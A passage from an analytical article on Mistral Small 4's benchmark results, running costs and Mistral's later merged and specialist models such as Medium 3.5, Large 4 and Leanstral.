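Small 4 may not have been much better with images than Mistral's models from the previous year. In June 2025, Mistral had already reported scores of 57.9% and 52.1% for a Magistral model on two versions of MMMU-Pro. The testing methods may differ, so a one-point difference means little. Mistral didn't publish a comparison with Pixtral, so its claim that Small 4 inherited Pixtral's abilities is untested.

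### Models of similar size

In Artificial Analysis' launch comparison of four open-weight models with about 120 billion parameters, Small 4 scored lowest but used the fewest tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the same index scores for the three competitors in a separate article on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Model, with reasoning | Intelligence Index | Output tokens for the index | GDPval-AA (office work) | AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) |
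|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 52 million | 871 | −30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 78 million | 962 | −50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 36 | 110 million | 1021 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 91 million | 1130 | −40 |

GDPval-AA tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a report, and compares their work in pairs. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, so the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one's work will be preferred to the other's. By the usual Elo formula, Small 4's work should be preferred to Qwen3.5's about 18% of the time and to GPT-OSS 120B's about 37% of the time.

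Small 4's Elo rating is 532 points higher than Small 3.2's, which is 339. That gap predicts that Small 4 would win about 96% of comparisons with its predecessor. Artificial Analysis points out that Small 4's rating is more than double Small 3.2's, but the ratio doesn't mean much because only differences count in Elo ratings.

Small 4 had the best score of the four models on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers. All four scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model can raise its score either by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more of the questions it would get wrong.

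Over the whole index, GPT-OSS 120B wrote 1.5 times as many tokens as Small 4, and Qwen3.5 wrote 1.75 times as many. This supports Mistral's claim that Small 4 is concise, though the difference is smaller than in Mistral's AA-LCR figures. Both competitors also solved more problems, so a customer who has to redo Small 4's poor work may not save anything.

The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, got less favourable results in its own tests, where Small 4 trailed both Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5 122B in accuracy and efficiency. It also praised Nemotron for its short reasoning traces, although Nemotron was the wordiest of the four models in Artificial Analysis' tests, so a model's conciseness evidently depends on the questions and settings.

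These results also show that one model can combine reasoning, coding and image input without Small 4's weaknesses. The Qwen3.5 models also accept images and have reasoning that can be turned on or off, and the version closest in size to Small 4 scored 15 points higher. However, that version uses more computation, with about 10 billion active parameters per token compared with Small 4's 6.5 billion.

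### What the two modes cost

Mistral charges the same per token for both modes, so the difference in cost comes from the length of the answers. The table shows what the output tokens for the Intelligence Index would have cost at spring 2026 prices, excluding the cost of input.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens for the index | Cost of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
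| Small 3.2 | $0.10 | $0.30 | 4.5 million | $1.35 |
| Small 4, reasoning off | $0.15 | $0.60 | 3.9 million | $2.34 |
| Small 4, reasoning on | $0.15 | $0.60 | 52 million | $31.20 |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | $0.50 | $1.50 | No figure | – |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | $2.00 | $5.00 | No figure | – |

Turning on reasoning multiplied the output cost by 13 and raised the index score by about 8 points. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on the task, since the score more than doubled on τ²-Bench but rose by only about a third on SciCode.

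The merger made reasoning cheaper and direct answers more expensive. Small 4's output tokens cost 60% less than Magistral Small's and 88% less than Magistral Medium's. Magistral Small's output would have cost $78 if it had used the same 52 million tokens, which is plausible because Mistral describes the two models as similarly wordy. But customers who only wanted quick answers paid twice as much per output token as they had for Small 3.2, even though Mistral says its servers can handle three times as many requests. They could avoid the increase by staying with Small 3.2, whose typical price among the companies still offering it later fell to $0.20.

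For agents, input can account for more of the cost than output. Vals AI reports averages of $1.39 and 554 seconds per test. Even at 180 tokens per second, Small 4 could write only about 100,000 tokens in that time, which would cost 6 cents. If both averages describe the same tasks, nearly all the cost came from resending the growing conversation. Short answers therefore save much less on agent tasks than Mistral's charts suggest.

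### Why the gains can't be credited to merging

Small 4 has about five times as many parameters as Small 3.2 or Magistral Small 1.2. A larger network can store more knowledge, which probably helps on science questions. Mistral also had at least six more months to improve its data and methods. But Small 4 uses only about a quarter as many parameters per token as the older models, which may limit its performance. Its 8.7-point lead over Magistral Small on the index could come from any of these changes, and combining reasoning, coding and image input in one model may even have reduced it.

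Small 4's reasoning and non-reasoning modes use the same parameters, so model size doesn't affect a comparison between them. Before Mistral combined the models, a customer who wanted more reasoning switched from Small 3.2 to Magistral Small 1.2. This raised the GPQA score by about 16 points and the IFBench score by 11, but slightly lowered the scores for customer support, command-line work and long documents. Turning on reasoning in Small 4 raised all five scores: GPQA by 20 points, IFBench by 15, customer support by 23, command-line work by 7 and long documents by 23.

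Magistral Small's reasoning helped mainly with self-contained questions, while Small 4's also helps when the model has to use tools or search through long documents. This fits with Mistral having trained the model on reasoning and agent work together, and it is probably the best evidence in these benchmarks that the merger brought a real benefit. It isn't proof, because Mistral could have trained a separate reasoning model on the same agent tasks. The jump in customer support also looks bigger because the score with reasoning off was so low.

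### The same model at 27, 20, 11 and 4

Small 4's index scores on Artificial Analysis may differ greatly depending on the date of the page, because Artificial Analysis repeatedly replaced tests in the index with harder ones.

| Index version | Small 4, reasoning on | Small 4, reasoning off | Another model on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, spring 2026 | 27 | 19 | Qwen3.5 122B: 42 |
| 4.1.1 | 20 | 12 | Grok 4.3 (high): 38 |
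| A later version, number not given | 11 | 9 (estimate) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high): 41 |
| 5.0, autumn 2026 | 4 | No score | Inkling 2 Mini: 20 |

Version 4.1.1, used in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, dropped IFBench and replaced the telephone support test with one about banking. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0 includes harder tests of command-line work, long office projects and changes to real software. Raschka says it again has four equally weighted groups, now for knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities.

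Comparing scores from different versions can therefore be misleading. Small 3.2 scored 15 points in spring and Small 4 scored 11 on a later version, but that doesn't mean the older model is better. Cost estimates aren't comparable across versions either. Artificial Analysis estimated that running Small 4 with reasoning on cost 10 cents per task on version 4.1.1, 2 cents on the next version in the table and 4 cents on version 5.0.

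On version 5.0, Small 4 scored 4, far below the best open-weight models of late 2026. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 20, and Artificial Analysis gives Mistral's own Large 4 a 26. Small 4's score equalled the rounded median for open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. On the previous version, it had been comfortably above the median.

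Small 4 was still unusually cheap and quick. It finished an average task in 1.7 minutes, against a median of 4.6 for similar models. On the version where Small 4 scored 11, Artificial Analysis put its cost at 2 cents per task, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting cost $1.24, roughly 60 times as much. Gemini scored 41, so the saving is useful mainly for simple tasks that Small 4 can do reliably.

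## What Mistral merged and kept separate afterwards

Mistral's product decisions after March 2026 give some idea of how much the company trusted the merged design. It can see unpublished test results and customer complaints, and it could lose business by replacing a good specialist model with a worse general one.

By the end of October, Mistral had released two more merged models, both larger than Small 4, and eleven dedicated models for speech, documents, formal proofs and other narrow tasks. Most of the dates below come from Mistral's *Changelog*. The dates for Robostral Navigate and Shieldstral come from *Models*, Mistral's list of its model families, and the date of Large 4's open weights comes from Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

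| Date in 2026 | Merged models | Dedicated models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Small 4 | Leanstral (formal proofs) |
| 23 March | – | Voxtral TTS (speech generation) |
| 28 April | Medium 3.5 | – |
| 23 June | – | OCR 4 (document reading) |
| 30 June | – | Leanstral 1.5 |
| 8 July | – | Robostral Navigate |
| 16 July | – | OCR 4.1 |
| 4 August | – | Shieldstral |
| 6 October | Large 4, preview | – |
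| 20 October | – | Voxtral 3 (four speech models) |
| 29 October | Large 4, open weights | – |

### Medium 3.5 takes over Le Chat and Vibe

Six weeks after Small 4, Mistral released Medium 3.5, which it calls its "first flagship merged model". Medium 3.5 accepts text and images and has the same two reasoning settings as Small 4. It replaced Medium 3.1 and Magistral in the Le Chat assistant, and Devstral 2 in Mistral's coding agent, Vibe.

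Medium 3.5 is a dense model, so it uses all 128 billion parameters for each token, about 20 times as many as Small 4 uses. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code* calls this a conservative choice that makes the model more expensive to run. Medium 3.5 also shows that Mistral didn't need a mixture of experts to merge these abilities.

Mistral hasn't explained why it didn't switch Le Chat and Vibe to Small 4 in March. For Vibe, the most likely reason is that Small 4 wasn't good enough at agent work. When Medium 3.5 later replaced Devstral 2 in Vibe, the model card attributed the change to "stronger agentic capabilities". It lists a score of 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified for Medium 3.5, compared with Devstral 2's 72.2%. Mistral published no such score for Small 4. If Small 4 had matched Devstral 2, Mistral could have made Vibe much cheaper to run by switching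 immediately. But the company may also have known that Medium 3.5 was nearly ready and not wanted to change models twice.

Switching Le Chat to Small 4 would have brought little improvement, because Small 4 performed only about as well as Medium 3.1 and Magistral Medium, the larger models that Medium 3.5 was built to replace.

Comparing Medium 3.5 with Devstral 2 is more informative than comparing Small 4 with the old 24-billion-parameter specialists. Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2 are both dense and almost the same size, so extra parameters can't explain much of the improvement. However, Medium 3.5 had over four more months of development, and it can reason before acting, which Mistral recommends for agentic coding. The result is therefore good evidence that a merged model can replace a coding specialist without being worse at coding, but it doesn't show that merging caused the gain.

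Medium 3.5 also scored 91.4% on τ³-Telecom, a customer-support test. Small 4 had scored 41.2% on a related test with reasoning on. But The Decoder notes that in Mistral's own charts, Medium 3.5 was far behind Claude on support for bank customers.

According to heise online's *Mistral AI*, Mistral charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Medium 3.5. That is 10 times Small 4's price for input and 12.5 times its price for output, so Small 4 remained the cheap option. Medium 3.5, the new flagship, was cheaper than Magistral Medium for input ($2.00) but more expensive for output ($5.00).

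Medium 3.5's modified MIT licence, which has exceptions for companies with large revenue, is more restrictive than Small 4's Apache 2.0 licence. Devstral 2 already had similar terms in December 2025, although The Decoder describes the Medium 3.5 licence as a break with Mistral's earlier practice. For users of Magistral Medium, which was never downloadable, the new terms are less restrictive.

A month after the release, Mistral combined its products too. Vibe is now a single agent with three modes: Work for office tasks, Code for programming and Chat for the old Le Chat experience. Such a product is easier to build with one model that handles all three kinds of request, since a user may start with a question, then ask for a search through their documents and then a script.

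Mistral lists Medium 3.5 as a version within the Medium 3.0 family, with Medium 3.0 as the base model. If that describes its training and not just its name, Medium 3.5 started from the same model as Magistral Medium, and Mistral could have averaged some of the two models' parameters. Outsiders can't check whether it did because Magistral Medium's weights aren't public.

### Which models Mistral retired

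Mistral deprecates a model by announcing its retirement, and the API stops accepting requests for the model after the retirement date. The table lists the planned dates and replacements from ChangeRadar's mid-June 2026 copy of Mistral's list.

| Model | Deprecated | Retirement date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 27 February | 31 March | Devstral 2 |
| Devstral Small 1.1 | 27 February | 31 May | Small 4 |
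| Devstral Medium 1.0 | 27 February | 31 May | Medium 3.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 27 February | 31 May | Medium 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30 April | 31 July | Small 4 |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | 30 April | 31 July | Small 4 |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 22 May | 31 July | Medium 3.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 22 May | 31 July | Medium 3.5 |

In most cases, Small 4 replaced small models and Medium 3.5 replaced larger ones. The exception was Devstral Small 2, which Mistral planned to withdraw two weeks after Small 4 came out. Mistral directed its users to Devstral 2, a specialist coding model five times its size, rather than Small 4.

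That entry may be out of date, since Mistral deprecated Devstral Small 2 before releasing Small 4. But Mistral has updated the entries for other models it deprecated on the same day. It now lists Small 4 as the replacement for Devstral Small 1.1 and Medium 3.5 as the replacement for Pixtral Large, and neither replacement was available in February. So Mistral named Small 4 as the successor to an older small coding model but not to its newest one. This is further weak evidence that Small 4 didn't match Devstral Small 2 as a coding agent.

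Mistral retired Devstral 2 after only six months as a paid API model and gave its users ten weeks' notice. In its *Model lifecycle policy*, Mistral now promises six months' notice for models in general use, though that rule may be newer than these retirements. The short notice suggests that Mistral was confident in Medium 3.5, or at least didn't want to keep both models running.

Retiring a model affects only Mistral's own service. Anyone who has downloaded Magistral Small or Devstral Small 2 can keep using it, and other companies can still host it. Customers who used Small 3.2 through Mistral had to find another host or move to the more expensive Small 4. Customers who relied on Magistral Medium had no way to keep it.

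Small 4 was still current in late 2026. Mistral recommends it for new projects on a documentation page that also lists a model from 22 October. Enterprise DNA, a directory of AI products, recorded an unchanged input price of $0.15 per million tokens until 25 November.

By then, Mistral was also selling a rival to Small 4, GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it added on 22 October. GLM 5.3 Flash accepts images, is meant for coding agents and other tool use, and can take in a million tokens at once. It is larger than Small 4, with 18 billion active parameters. On Mistral's API, it costs the same as Small 4 for input and slightly less for output, at $0.50 per million tokens. Mistral would have less reason to sell it if Small 4 were still competitive for this work, though Mistral may just want to offer customers a choice.

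### Large 4 and its three reasoning modes

Mistral used the merged approach again in Mistral Large 4, a much larger model. It is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA processors in its own European data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights three weeks after the preview. ChangeRadar lists the licence as "other", so it doesn't seem to be the standard Apache licence that Small 4 has.

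Mistral spent those three weeks on further reinforcement learning, with the largest gains in coding and defending against cyberattacks. According to Mistral, Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, rose from 28% to 41%, while output tokens fell by 30%. Mistral trained the general model directly, whereas in 2025 it had put this kind of training into a separate Devstral model.

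The extra training may have weakened Large 4 on other coding tasks. In the preview, the model scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench and 61.7% and 59.4% on two other coding tests. The average of the three is 49.8%, the same score Mistral reported for the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. After the extra training, Mistral reported 48% on the index, despite the large gain on Terminal-Bench. If the index was still a plain average of the same tests, the other two scores must have fallen by about 9 points each. But Artificial Analysis had measured the earlier figures privately, before launching its new testing setup, and the tests or settings may have changed. The figures don't prove that any scores fell, but they are a reason to check for losses elsewhere after training on one skill.

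Mistral also changed the reasoning setting in the released version of Large 4, which has low, medium and high modes. "Low" replaces "none", and "high" is the default. Mistral recommends "low" for simple tasks and "medium", which Small 4 lacks, for everyday ones.

With this change, users also can no longer switch reasoning off entirely in Mistral's largest model. Mistral had merged its instruct and reasoning families by giving each a mode, and seven months later it replaced the instruct mode with a small amount of reasoning. Small 4 may be the better fit for a business that wants short, cheap, predictable answers.

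In the preview announcement, Mistral said Large 4 would be the foundation for "a new generation of specialized and optimized Mistral models". None seems to have appeared by early December. The Voxtral 3 speech models came out two weeks after the preview, but Mistral's changelog doesn't connect them with Large 4.

### The models that stayed separate

In late June 2026, Mistral's *Models Overview* divided the company's current frontier models into six generalists, including Small 4 and Medium 3.5, and nine specialists. The specialists handled speech, document reading, code completion, moderation and the conversion of code into a searchable form. None was a reasoning model or a coding agent. The page still included Devstral 2 among the featured models at the top, but listed it as a legacy model further down.

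Speech is the clearest example of a job Mistral kept separate. In October, it released one new model for generating speech and three for transcribing it, including one for live conversations. On the same day, it launched Voice Agents, a service that uses one model to transcribe a caller's words, a language model to produce a reply and a third model to turn the reply into speech. This resembles the arrangement Lample suggested in March for difficult spoken questions. Each model can be as small as its job allows, and Mistral can replace one without retraining the others.

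Mistral's decision to keep document reading separate is more surprising, because Small 4 and Medium 3.5 can both read images. A user can give either one a scanned invoice and ask for the total. But a company that processes thousands of invoices may need to know where on the page each figure came from and how reliable the reading is. OCR 4 returns the paragraphs, tables, equations and signatures on a page in reading order, each with a label and its position, and OCR 4.1 can add a confidence score to each block. Image input in the general models therefore replaced Pixtral, which was for conversations about pictures, but not the document-reading service.

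Mistral kept Codestral, its code-completion model, as a separate product, which suggests that people mostly do code completion separately from other coding tasks. Codestral proposes the next piece of code while a programmer types, so it has to respond almost immediately, and it doesn't need to plan or run tests as an agent does. However, its newest version dates from July 2025, and Mistral didn't update it in the months after Small 4. Continuing to sell it is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate policy than Mistral's steady releases in speech and document reading.

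Mistral also hasn't merged its smallest models. Ministral 3, from December 2025, has separate instruct and reasoning versions in three sizes, and the changelog shows no successor up to late October. The family may not have been due for an update. Someone who needs a small Mistral model on their own hardware still has to choose between a fast version and a reasoning one.

### Leanstral, a specialist built from Small 4

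Leanstral writes proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mistral released it on the same day as Small 4, introducing a new specialist model while announcing the end of the old ones. In the archived March announcement, Mistral argued that existing systems were built around large general models or focused on single problems. It intended Leanstral to be efficient and to work in realistic collections of formal proofs.

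Leanstral shares Small 4's base. Mistral's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* describes version 1.5 as part of the Small 4 family, with the same size, 128 experts, image input and two reasoning settings. Leanstral is therefore specialized only by its training. It needs as much memory as Small 4, and a company that wants both has to store a second set of 119 billion parameters.

Mistral's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes three stages of extra training for version 1.5. Mistral first put the model through mid-training, a further round of training before post-training. It then trained the model to imitate good examples and finally used reinforcement learning with two kinds of exercise. In one, the model submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until the proof passes or the budget runs out. In the other, it works as a coding agent in a folder of files, editing proofs, running commands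 and checking which steps are still missing.

This task suits a dedicated model because Lean can check the answers automatically, and Small 4's low running cost matters because each problem takes so much text. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, Leanstral 1.5 solved 44 with up to 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with up to 4 million. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer.

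The model is also useful for ordinary software. Mistral had it write properties that the code in 57 projects should have, then try to prove or disprove them. The model reported 47 violations. Of these, 11 were real bugs, including 5 new ones. One bug was an overflow in a function for decoding numbers that occurred only with the largest possible input.

Mistral doesn't give Small 4's scores on these tests, so readers can't tell how much the specialized training added. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AIProver* that even narrower training still helps. They trained Leanstral 1.5 further to translate research-level theorems and proofs into Lean, and redesigned the software that ran it as an agent. The share of problems translated correctly within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%, though part of the gain came from the new software.

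Mistral offered Leanstral in its API only temporarily, under its "Labs" label for free, experimental models that it doesn't recommend for production. The first version was due to retire on 30 June, the day version 1.5 became available. Version 1.5 was due to retire on 30 September, with no replacement named. Mistral released Large 4 six days after that date. It may have used Leanstral's training tasks for Large 4, but the timing alone doesn't show that. The weights of Leanstral 1.5 are still free to use under Apache 2.0.

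### Did Mistral abandon specialists?

The retirements and the new flagships are the best evidence that Mistral gave up on specialist models. Within five months of releasing Small 4, it ended three product lines, and none has had a new version since. When it wanted a better coding agent, it trained Medium 3.5 and then Large 4 instead of another Devstral. It also made reasoning, Magistral's whole purpose, a setting instead of a separate product line.

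Mistral seems to have merged the skills that people combine in one conversation or coding session, and kept dedicated models for jobs with a different kind of output, a tight cost limit or a need for unusually deep training. It is unlikely to have decided against specialist models, since it released four new speech models in October and updated its document reader twice in the summer.

Leanstral is the hardest model for this account to explain. It has the same input and output types as Small 4, costs as much to run, and does work that overlaps with both coding and mathematical reasoning. Its experimental status suggests Mistral thought the skill wasn't ready to merge, which would match Lample's description of teams that first develop a capability separately. If so, a later general model should include it. Mistral hasn't said whether Large 4 does.

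Mistral plans to build specialized models from Large 4, much as it built Magistral Small and Devstral from a general model, Mistral Small 3.1, in 2025. It seems to be repeating a cycle in which it trains specialists from a general model and puts their skills into the next one. Customers who adopt one of the new specialists might therefore see Mistral replace it with a general model within a year or so, as it did with Devstral 2.
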